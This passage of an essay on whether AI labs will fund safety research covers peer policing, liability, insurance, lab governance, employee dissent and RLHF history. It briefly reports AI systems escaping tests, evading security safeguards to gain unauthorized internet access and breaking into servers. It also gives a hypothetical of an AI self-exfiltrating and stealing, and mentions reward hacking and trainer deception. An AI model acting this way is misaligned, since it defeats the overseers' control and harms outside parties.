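Even if customers can't tell careful labs from careless ones, labs might watch one another and put pressure on those that are careless. A disaster at any lab could drive customers away from all of them and bring strict regulation to the whole industry.

American nuclear utilities began policing one another's safety after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, with some inspectors drawn from other utilities. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the system *Hostages of Each Other* because another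 accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power across the country.

Plants ran much more smoothly over the following two decades, but the government also tightened its rules, so INPO's own contribution is hard to isolate. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but peer pressure didn't get it to improve. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing report, and the utility's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power to close plants.

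Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having a few prominent companies, a worried public and a shared stake in avoiding the first disaster. The rivalry between labs is the most important difference. Utilities of that period mostly had regional monopolies, so one that taught another how to prevent accidents lost no customers. Labs compete for the same customers, and a lab with a reputation for caution might even gain from a competitor's scandal. Goldman reports that Amodei dismissed OpenAI's messaging during the Pentagon dispute as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and she asks how much cooperation anyone can expect from such rivals. (By September, according to OpenAI, the two companies had an active safety partnership.)

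INPO could also cover all or nearly all the plants whose failure would damage the American industry's standing at home, but an American body for AI would have no authority over developers abroad or people who modify a downloaded model. INPO mainly spread good practice for machines that engineers already understood, whereas much catastrophic-risk research is a search for methods that nobody has found yet.

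Even an industry that policed itself perfectly would spend only enough to protect its own sales, as would labs that pooled their research. The nuclear utilities also got their warning from an accident mild enough to survive, while the first serious AI accident may be worse. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

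## Would liability make labs pay for the risk?

Customers pay a lab to prevent their own losses, but tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, can make the lab pay for losses to other people. If a lab must pay for all the harm it causes, the externality becomes the lab's own cost, which gives it a financial reason to fund research that prevents the harm.

Suppose a lab's model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would kill 1,000 people who have never dealt with the lab. At $10 million a life, the harm is $10 billion, but the lab would lose only $1 billion in sales. Research that halves the chance is worth $10 million to the lab, so the lab won't fund it if it costs $50 million. If the lab also owed the full $10 billion in damages, the research would be worth $110 million to it.

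Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says liability's key advantage is that the government doesn't need to know how to make AI safe (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). The labs have most of the expertise, and liability gives them a reason to use it.

How much safety research liability encourages depends on the legal standard. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, victims must show that the lab failed to take reasonable care, and in practice courts tend to compare its conduct with the best practice in the industry. A lab that matches its competitors is fairly safe from lawsuits even if everyone's methods are poor, and a court is unlikely to blame it for not using a method that nobody has invented. Under strict liability, the lab pays for the harm even if it was careful, so research that makes the harm less likely saves it money. American courts already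 apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI is much the same.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses how this weakens the incentive to be careful. An injurer treats any loss larger than its assets as if it equalled them.

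A lab worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it. Research that cuts the chance of this disaster by 1 percentage point is therefore worth $100 billion to the victims but no more than $10 billion to the lab. Research that would limit the damage to $2 trillion is worth nothing to the lab, because it would be bankrupt either way.

Liability may add even less than that. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion lab, the catastrophe itself wipes out the company. The owners have nothing left for a court to take, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason to prevent the catastrophe.

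Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is less worried that AI companies would be judgment-proof (unable to pay damages). Trout asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Google and Microsoft easily could, and Trout concluded in late 2025 that competition was a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic looked more fragile then, but they have grown a great deal since. At $10 million a life, though, $20 billion covers only 2,000 deaths, so being able to pay it is little evidence that a company could pay for a catastrophe that kills millions.

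Bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits, which can make a company more careful than Shavell's reasoning implies. But Trout notes that the prospect of future profits makes a company less careful if its main fear is falling behind its competitors, because it will protect those profits by spending on speed.

### Proving the case

Victims have to prove that a lab's model caused the harm before the lab pays anything. If one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third deploys it, most American states let a victim collect the full amount from any of the companies responsible, which can then recover a share from the others. Suing is much harder when no single model is to blame, for instance if many AI agents react to one another and crash a financial market. If the victims of a $100 billion disaster have a one-in-five chance of winning, the lab should expect to pay $20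 billion, so preventing the disaster is worth only a fifth as much to the lab as it would be under full liability.

Even a successful lawsuit may undercount the harm. Weil told Filan that American damages for a death tend to be somewhat lower than the figures agencies use, largely because tort law leaves out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Liability also could not be imposed after an extinction, because there would be no court and nobody to sue.

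### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't cover the worst disasters. In his 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes making labs pay for those disasters in advance, through punitive damages when something smaller goes wrong. Courts would add these to compensation for the actual harm, because nobody could bring a lawsuit after a catastrophe.

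Suppose an AI system copies itself to outside servers and steals money before anyone can shut it down. The victims sue. Experts persuade the jury that by releasing the system, the lab took a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million risk of human extinction, which are the odds Weil used as an illustration in the interview. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the expected harm is:

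| Disaster | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Extinction | 1 in 1 million | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 billion |
| Total | | | $4.4 billion |

Awarding $4.4 billion would not be enough, because the lab would have paid nothing if it had taken the same risk without a near miss. If the chance of the near miss was 10%, the award has to be $44 billion for the lab to pay $4.4 billion on average. A $1 trillion lab could afford that, but Weil believes the largest insurance policies cover only around $10 billion. Counting everyone in the world at the American value would raise the award to more than $800 billion.

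Suppose that a $1 billion research project would halve all these risks, including the risk of the near miss. Without punitive damages, the project is worth about $50 million to the lab's owners, because it makes them less likely to lose their $1 trillion company. Punitive damages add $2.2 billion to that value, which gives the lab good reason to do the research.

The plan depends on near misses being reasonably common. If the chance of one were only 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $4.4 trillion. The lab could pay at most $1 trillion, so it would pay an average of $1 billion for a risk that costs the public $4.4 billion. In a discussion below his summary, Weil conceded that the plan wouldn't work very well if companies expected warning shots to be rare.

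Labs might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the larger danger. A lab in the example could train its models not to steal small sums, and so cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%. If a jury would still award $44 billion after a near miss, the lab's expected damages would fall by nearly $4 billion, but the risk of catastrophe would be unchanged. Weil would guard against this by basing the award on how much the measures that prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger danger. Applying that test would require an understanding of AI failures that researchers don't yet have.

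The award would also depend on which expert the jury believed. If it believed one who put the risk of extinction at 1 in 100,000, the award would rise from $44 billion to $350 billion. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate in every case, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because a lab responds to what it expects to pay on average. He also told Filan that regulators have a harder task because they must judge both the size of the risk and what labs should do about it. This is a fair reply to people who prefer detailed safety rules, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that nobody can estimate the risk.

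American law doesn't currently allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change this. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. Under that guideline, a $44 billion award would require a near miss that caused almost $5 billion of harm.

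Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should play a secondary role, and that regulation is probably a better choice than tort law if a country can have only one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answered that liability directly addresses the central problem, that labs impose risks on outsiders.

### Tan's deposit

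David Tan's race model shows why a shared catastrophe may not slow the racers down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he claims that private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is extinction. His version of liability is a large deposit that a lab would hand over before deploying its AI. The lab would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan agrees that a penalty triggered by extinction would be useless.

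In the earlier example, the AI had a 60% chance of being safe and cost $100 billion to deploy, and each player wanted to deploy first once the AI was worth $167 billion. By Tan's formula, a $500 billion deposit raises that threshold to $500 billion. To make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together, the deposit would have to be $6 trillion, twice what each would lose in a catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post the full amount for global ruin, and that a player may knowingly forfeit a smaller deposit if losing the race would be worse.

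His formula assumes that the player loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which doesn't quite match his description. If every uncertified launch forfeits the deposit, the threshold for such a launch is $1 trillion. With a certificate, the deposit has no effect, and the threshold is still $167 billion.

Tan is right that a penalty can deter a lab from risking extinction if the lab pays it before the disaster. But the lab would then have reason to fund whatever research earned it the certificate. That research would reduce the risk of extinction only if the certifiers could recognize a dangerous system.

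### When insurers pay for research

Insurance can also make a lab pay before a disaster. If a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost its insurer $2 billion, the premium has to be at least $20 million a year. Research that halves the chance could save the lab $10 million a year, if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. The law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help.

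Insurers don't always try to make their customers safer. With small policies, they often wait for claims and then adjust their prices. If one insurer pays for safety research, its competitors can offer lower premiums to the customers it has made safer, so insurers face the same spillovers as labs. If the law is vague, hiring lawyers may be cheaper than preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have helped clients keep damaging information about security failures out of court.

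Trout expects an insurer to do the most to prevent losses when it is specialized, has no competitors, and covers a few large customers for enormous losses under strict liability. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants and sets premiums partly by what they find. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates cars' crash safety and develops safer technology.

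Trout would therefore require the few frontier labs to carry policies of perhaps $2 billion or more against specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, as they normally would, and a lab could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects ordinary commercial cover to be available only up to a little over $500 million. The labs would probably have to form a mutual insurer, or the government could force insurers to cover them jointly.

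Because the labs would own the mutual insurer, they would keep whatever it saved on claims. Suppose four labs each have a 2% chance a year of a $2 billion claim, and a $50 million annual research program would halve that chance. The program would save each lab $20 million a year, so none would pay for it alone, but it would save the mutual $80 million. No lab could free-ride by staying out, because the law would require all of them to insure. Trout expects such an insurer to support tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents and possibly interpretability.

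But the mutual's research budget would depend on the size of its policies, not the size of the danger. If a disaster does $10 trillion of harm and the policy pays $2 billion, cutting its probability by 1 percentage point is worth $20 million to the mutual and $100 billion to the public. Larger policies would narrow this gap, but the entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover only a ninth of the harm.

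No company can insure against extinction. Trout hopes that work on smaller catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction, which is plausible where the two have the same causes. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they failed to imagine, such as the attacks of September 11, and they find it harder to reduce losses that criminals cause. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might avoid research that raised the standard of care, since all its customers would then have to meet the higher standard.

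### Findings that make rivals safer

Making a lab pay for all the harm it causes gives it no financial reason to reduce the harm its rivals cause. Suppose three fully liable labs each have a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $2 billion research program would halve that chance for any lab that used the results. If one lab funds the research and publishes it, that lab saves $1 billion in expected damages but loses $1 billion overall, while its two rivals gain $1 billion each.

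The lab could instead try to sell the method to its rivals. Full liability would make them willing to pay more for it, because preventing harm to the public would reduce the damages they owe. But the lab would still face Arrow's problem that buyers can't judge information before they have it.

A lab can also reduce its liability by waiting for other people's research. Weil told Filan that if a lab wasn't confident in its system, he would want it to wait six months, for example until better interpretability tools were available. Waiting makes the public safer, but somebody still has to pay for the tools.

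Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes giving labs a stake in one another's safety by making them jointly cover damages that the responsible lab can't pay, with riskier labs paying more (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). If a lab worth $100 billion caused $160 billion of harm, a competitor that had to cover half of the remaining $60 billion would owe $30 billion. A finding that cut the chance of that disaster by 1 percentage point would save the competitor an expected $300 million, even if it didn't make the competitor's own models any safer.

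American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975, when Congress required them to share one another's excess losses from any major accident. But as Trout points out, they began policing one another and formed a mutual only after Three Mile Island.

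## Is preventing catastrophe in a lab's own long-run interest?

Even a lab that doesn't expect to be sued has reason to prevent a catastrophe, because its owners and staff could lose the company and their lives. Whether that reason is strong enough to make the lab fund safety research depends on how much risk the research removes.

### Counting lives as well as shares

The $1 trillion lab in the earlier example could spend $1 billion on a project that cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Counting only their company, the project is worth $100 million to the owners. The lives of 5,000 employees, valued at $10 million each, come to $50 billion, so cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth another $5 million. That makes the project worth $105 million to the lab's owners and staff. It is still worth $340 billion to Americans, so the ratio of its value to Americans to its value to the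 lab falls from 3,400 to about 3,240.

Anthropic is close to this example. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company has more than 5,000 employees and that its market value has slipped towards $1 trillion, from about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November.

Very rich people would presumably pay more than most to stay alive, but there are few of them. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), or roughly 1.4% of the company. That stake would be worth $14 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. If each founder valued their own life at the whole $14 billion, that would add only $10 million to the project's value.

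Ordinary shareholders could make a bigger difference. Suppose a million Americans own the lab in equal parts. The project costs each of them $1,000. It is worth $100 to each as an investor and another $1,000 as a person who might die, so they should all vote for it even though it loses the company money. If every American owned an equal part, the project's private and social value would be the same. But managers don't usually count their shareholders' survival as part of the return, and in Anthropic's case the public's shares can't decide a vote.

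### What a percentage point is worth

Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion to the owners, counting only the value of the company. If a lab could achieve that for a few billion dollars, it would have reason to run a large programme even if it cared only about its own value.

Some people who run labs think the risk is large. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). Removing a tenth of a 10% risk would lower it by one percentage point. One lab's research probably can't do this unless other labs use it too, since their models account for part of the danger.

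The main uncertainty is how much it costs to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. In Jones's baseline, $1 billion cuts the risk by about 1 in 9 million, which would be worth only about $110,000 to the lab's owners.

### Olson's large member

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why one member of a group will sometimes pay for a collective good alone. Let F be the member's share of the group's total benefit, and MB the benefit to the whole group of one more unit, which costs MC. The member and the group would stop at different points:

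the member stops when F × MB = MC

the group would stop when MB = MC

If F, the member's share of the group's benefit, is large enough, the first unit is worth buying even without help from others, which is why Ana kept her lamp. But because F is less than 1, the member stops buying too soon. For the $1 trillion lab, F is about 1/3,400, so it stops when its last dollar of research still produces $3,400 of benefit for Americans.

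Suppose the first $1 billion of research cuts the risk by one percentage point, and each further billion achieves half as much as the one before.

| Billion spent | Cut in the risk, percentage points | Worth to the lab's owners | Worth to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $10 billion | $34 trillion |
| Fourth | 0.125 | $1.25 billion | $4.25 trillion |
| Fifth | 0.0625 | $625 million | $2.1 trillion |
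| Sixteenth | 0.00003 | $305,000 | $1.04 billion |
| Seventeenth | 0.000015 | $153,000 | $519 million |

The lab spends $4 billion, while Americans would want it to spend $16 billion. Self-interest alone still leads it to remove 1.875 of the 2 points of risk that research could remove. But spending the other $12 billion would be worth about $4.2 trillion to Americans. If returns diminished more slowly, the lab would leave more of the risk in place.

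Olson also observed that small members of a group tend to exploit large ones. Once the first lab has published $4 billion of research, a rival worth $100 billion would value the next $1 billion at $62.5 million, so it would contribute nothing.

### Why a lab might hold back anyway

Disbelief in the danger doesn't explain much at Anthropic. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, puts the risk above 10% within ten years. Disbelief may explain more about investors. A person can also believe in the danger but think that their own lab has it under control. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

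A lab may also doubt that research will work in time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026)). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026)). If Lifland is right, even a generous research budget might do little for a single lab, because it can't secure those years by itself. As in the race models, competition can also make delay harmful even to a lab that fears the outcome.

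Short horizons explain underinvestment in AI safety less well than they would explain inaction on climate change. According to Trent, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Few executives plan to retire before then. Their pay could still steer them toward releasing popular new models, which help a lab's shares outperform others. Lowering the risk of extinction gives a lab's shares no such advantage, because it makes nearly every long-lived asset more valuable.

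Labs have accepted some delays. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. In November Anthropic postponed pre-training (the first, most general stage of training) for its next model until at least January, although no incident had prompted the delay. It also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving future ones.

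These steps are small. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, although he thinks the model behind this number is slightly too pessimistic. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A lab with Olson's incentives would behave this way, but so would one that sincerely thought a short delay was enough.

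### Control by people with other motives

The calculation so far assumes that a lab's leaders want only money and survival. Anthropic's founders say they want more than that, and they have built a company that lets them act on those other aims.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors could approve the $1 billion project in the example even though it would cost the owners $900 million, but the law does little to make them approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and most of the people a catastrophe would kill have no stake.

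Two special shares keep public shareholders from controlling Anthropic. According to the company's filing, one belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally elect a majority of the board. The co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, and that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

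A fund therefore can't vote to cut or increase Anthropic's safety spending. Investors still have some influence because Anthropic needs their money. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion in commitments for computing power, against $131 billion on hand.

The Trust is less of a safeguard than its name might suggest. In October its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and he reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Fortune (2026) had reported in June, before the terms of the share sale were public, that a supermajority of investors could also terminate the Trust. For now, a great deal depends on what the seven founders want.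 They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so personal wealth is probably not their main motive.

### Restraint that rivals do not match

Amodei argues that a careful lab can improve the whole industry by starting a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they may have to copy its practices to compete for staff. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. The evidence is one chief executive's recollection, but if he is right, the labour market rewards some practices that customers don't. It probably rewards visible practices more than obscure research.

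Anthropic has been much more cautious about promising to slow down alone. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment and said it would pause only if it were leading the field and there were a material risk of catastrophe. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that pausing alone would just let less careful labs take the lead. In June the company said it would pause if its competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

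Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing, where Anthropic accepts embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest of its plan for slower development to apply across the industry. He also says Anthropic tells investors there that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic admits in the filing that pursuing the best models could conflict with safety, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The training delay it announced a month later went a little further than its position in the filing required.

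Kaplan's argument is sound if a pause changes only who leads. But in Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab slowing down alone reduced risk about a quarter as much as a rule applied to all three would. A lab that gave full weight to the public's losses might slow down alone for that reduction.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances left it no choice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the decision about a slowdown to an industry whose companies are competing for customers and investment, particularly when the man proposing the slowdown runs the leading company.

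### How far employees can act as a check

Labs depend on a small number of skilled people, many of whom joined because they were worried about AI. If enough of them refused to work for a careless lab, its owners would have to address their concerns.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but they did not threaten to stop work. In September, Amodei used their phrase for his own plan. He proposed it because AI progress had recently sped up and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

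Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei published the plan. The resignation may have affected the timing, but nothing in Amodei's explanation confirms this. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and was trying to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

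The dispute at OpenAI was about what employees may tell outsiders. Around the start of October, the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

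Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, and they wrote in a joint letter that such abrupt dismissals discourage others from speaking openly. OpenAI disputes this, saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A lab needs to protect secrets, some of them dangerous, but employees who are unsure what they may share with an evaluator will probably share less, whatever the reason for these dismissals.

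Departures may also weaken internal pressure on a lab. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the people who care most about an organization's failings are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics.

Speaking out has the same economics as the research. Suppose that by resigning in protest, an employee would forfeit $20 million in shares and lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million. That reduction would be worth $10 to her, counting only the risk to her own life, and $3.4 billion to Americans as a whole.

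## What happened when reinforcement learning from human feedback became profitable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research that makes money. Researchers who worried about catastrophe developed it, and within six years it was a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Its history is evidence about which safety problems companies will pay to solve, and whether solving them makes everyone safer.

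### How RLHF works

A lab begins with a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes fluently but is a poor assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with three more questions, as a web page might. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps for making the model more useful.

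1. People compare answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The lab collects a large number of these choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A is 2 points ahead, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.
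3. The main model practices against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, the lab typically maximizes the average of

r(x) − β × D(x)

Here x is an answer, D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how much the drift counts. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, so the main model can learn to write answers that score well for bad reasons. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story about an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

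RLHF is useful because people can often recognize a good answer even when they couldn't write one themselves or define "good" in a formula.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. In June 2017, he, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a paper showing that it could work for Atari games and simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the software did.

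Amodei wanted to try the method on language, but the models of the time were too weak. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. A team at OpenAI under Geoffrey Irving finished its first version of the method for language that year. Christiano took over when Irving left, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

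In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison measured which answers people liked, not how much each model knew. A smaller model costs less to run, so this result was worth money. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* predicted that even people interested only in capabilities would take notice.

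ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. In early 2023, van der Merwe and Stafforini reported in *#7* of their newsletter Future Matters that Microsoft was investing another $10 billion in OpenAI and that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it took in releasing AI products. According to Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023), RLHF was increasingly central across the industry by October, and companies that had doubted it, such as Cohere, were trying hard to hire people who could build it.

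Labs have since found ways to use fewer human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model makes many of the comparisons, using written principles, although Interconnects pointed out that the method still relied on a model trained with something like RLHF. Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

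The bigger change has been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Interconnects described how developers first used such tasks to create comparisons cheaply, by pairing a correct answer with one containing an error. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 then showed how much models could improve when developers rewarded correct answers directly. Human preferences still matter where no program can check the answer, as with advice or essays.

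### Christiano's defense

Some people in AI safety came to regard RLHF as a mistake because it helped sell the technology they feared. Christiano responded to this criticism less than two months after ChatGPT's release.

He thinks researchers learn more about the hard problems of alignment by building a basic solution and studying how it fails than by arguing about failures in advance. More ambitious methods also use the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and are trained on the judge's verdicts. Researchers had to learn how to train a model on expensive human judgments before they could test debate.

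The main charge against RLHF is that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that it made little difference to revenue, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, somebody else also became more likely to develop it. He "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

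He also doubts that slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful would do much good. He compares this to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. If AI seemed less capable than it was, people would invest less now and then catch up abruptly. He would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since at $1 billion spending could still grow very fast. He expects these effects to cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of a slowdown.

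Another worry is that RLHF hides faults instead of fixing them, because it teaches a model to avoid what looks bad, and some bad behavior looks fine. Christiano accepts this but points out that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or train one with weak raters and have stronger ones check it. He also thinks that if RLHF hadn't existed, companies would probably have found another quick fix rather than looked for a deeper solution.

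Some critics consider RLHF more dangerous than imitation, which he thinks is probably false for equally useful models, though he is unsure. He concedes most to those who think no method based on human judgments can align advanced AI, accepting that if they are right, most of the benefits he claims aren't real. He thinks nobody knows yet how likely such training is to produce a model that deceives its trainers, and that the existing arguments can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

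### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. By setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, he argued, ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and most of its success was due to RLHF. (His figure is an estimate for the whole industry and has nothing to do with Microsoft's $10 billion.)

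Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, easy public access and a better underlying model. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and he expected another product, perhaps GPT-4, to show them soon.

Habryka and Christiano were closer on the $10 billion, itself a guess, than they first appeared. Habryka was guessing that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. Another commenter thought the total was far too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make ChatGPT's share 20%.

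Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go toward building human-level AI. He also worried that the race between Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder to pass.

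How much RLHF is to blame for this is a separate question. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that raters had scored highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and such tests are a poor guide to how often a chatbot will embarrass its owner when the public provokes it.

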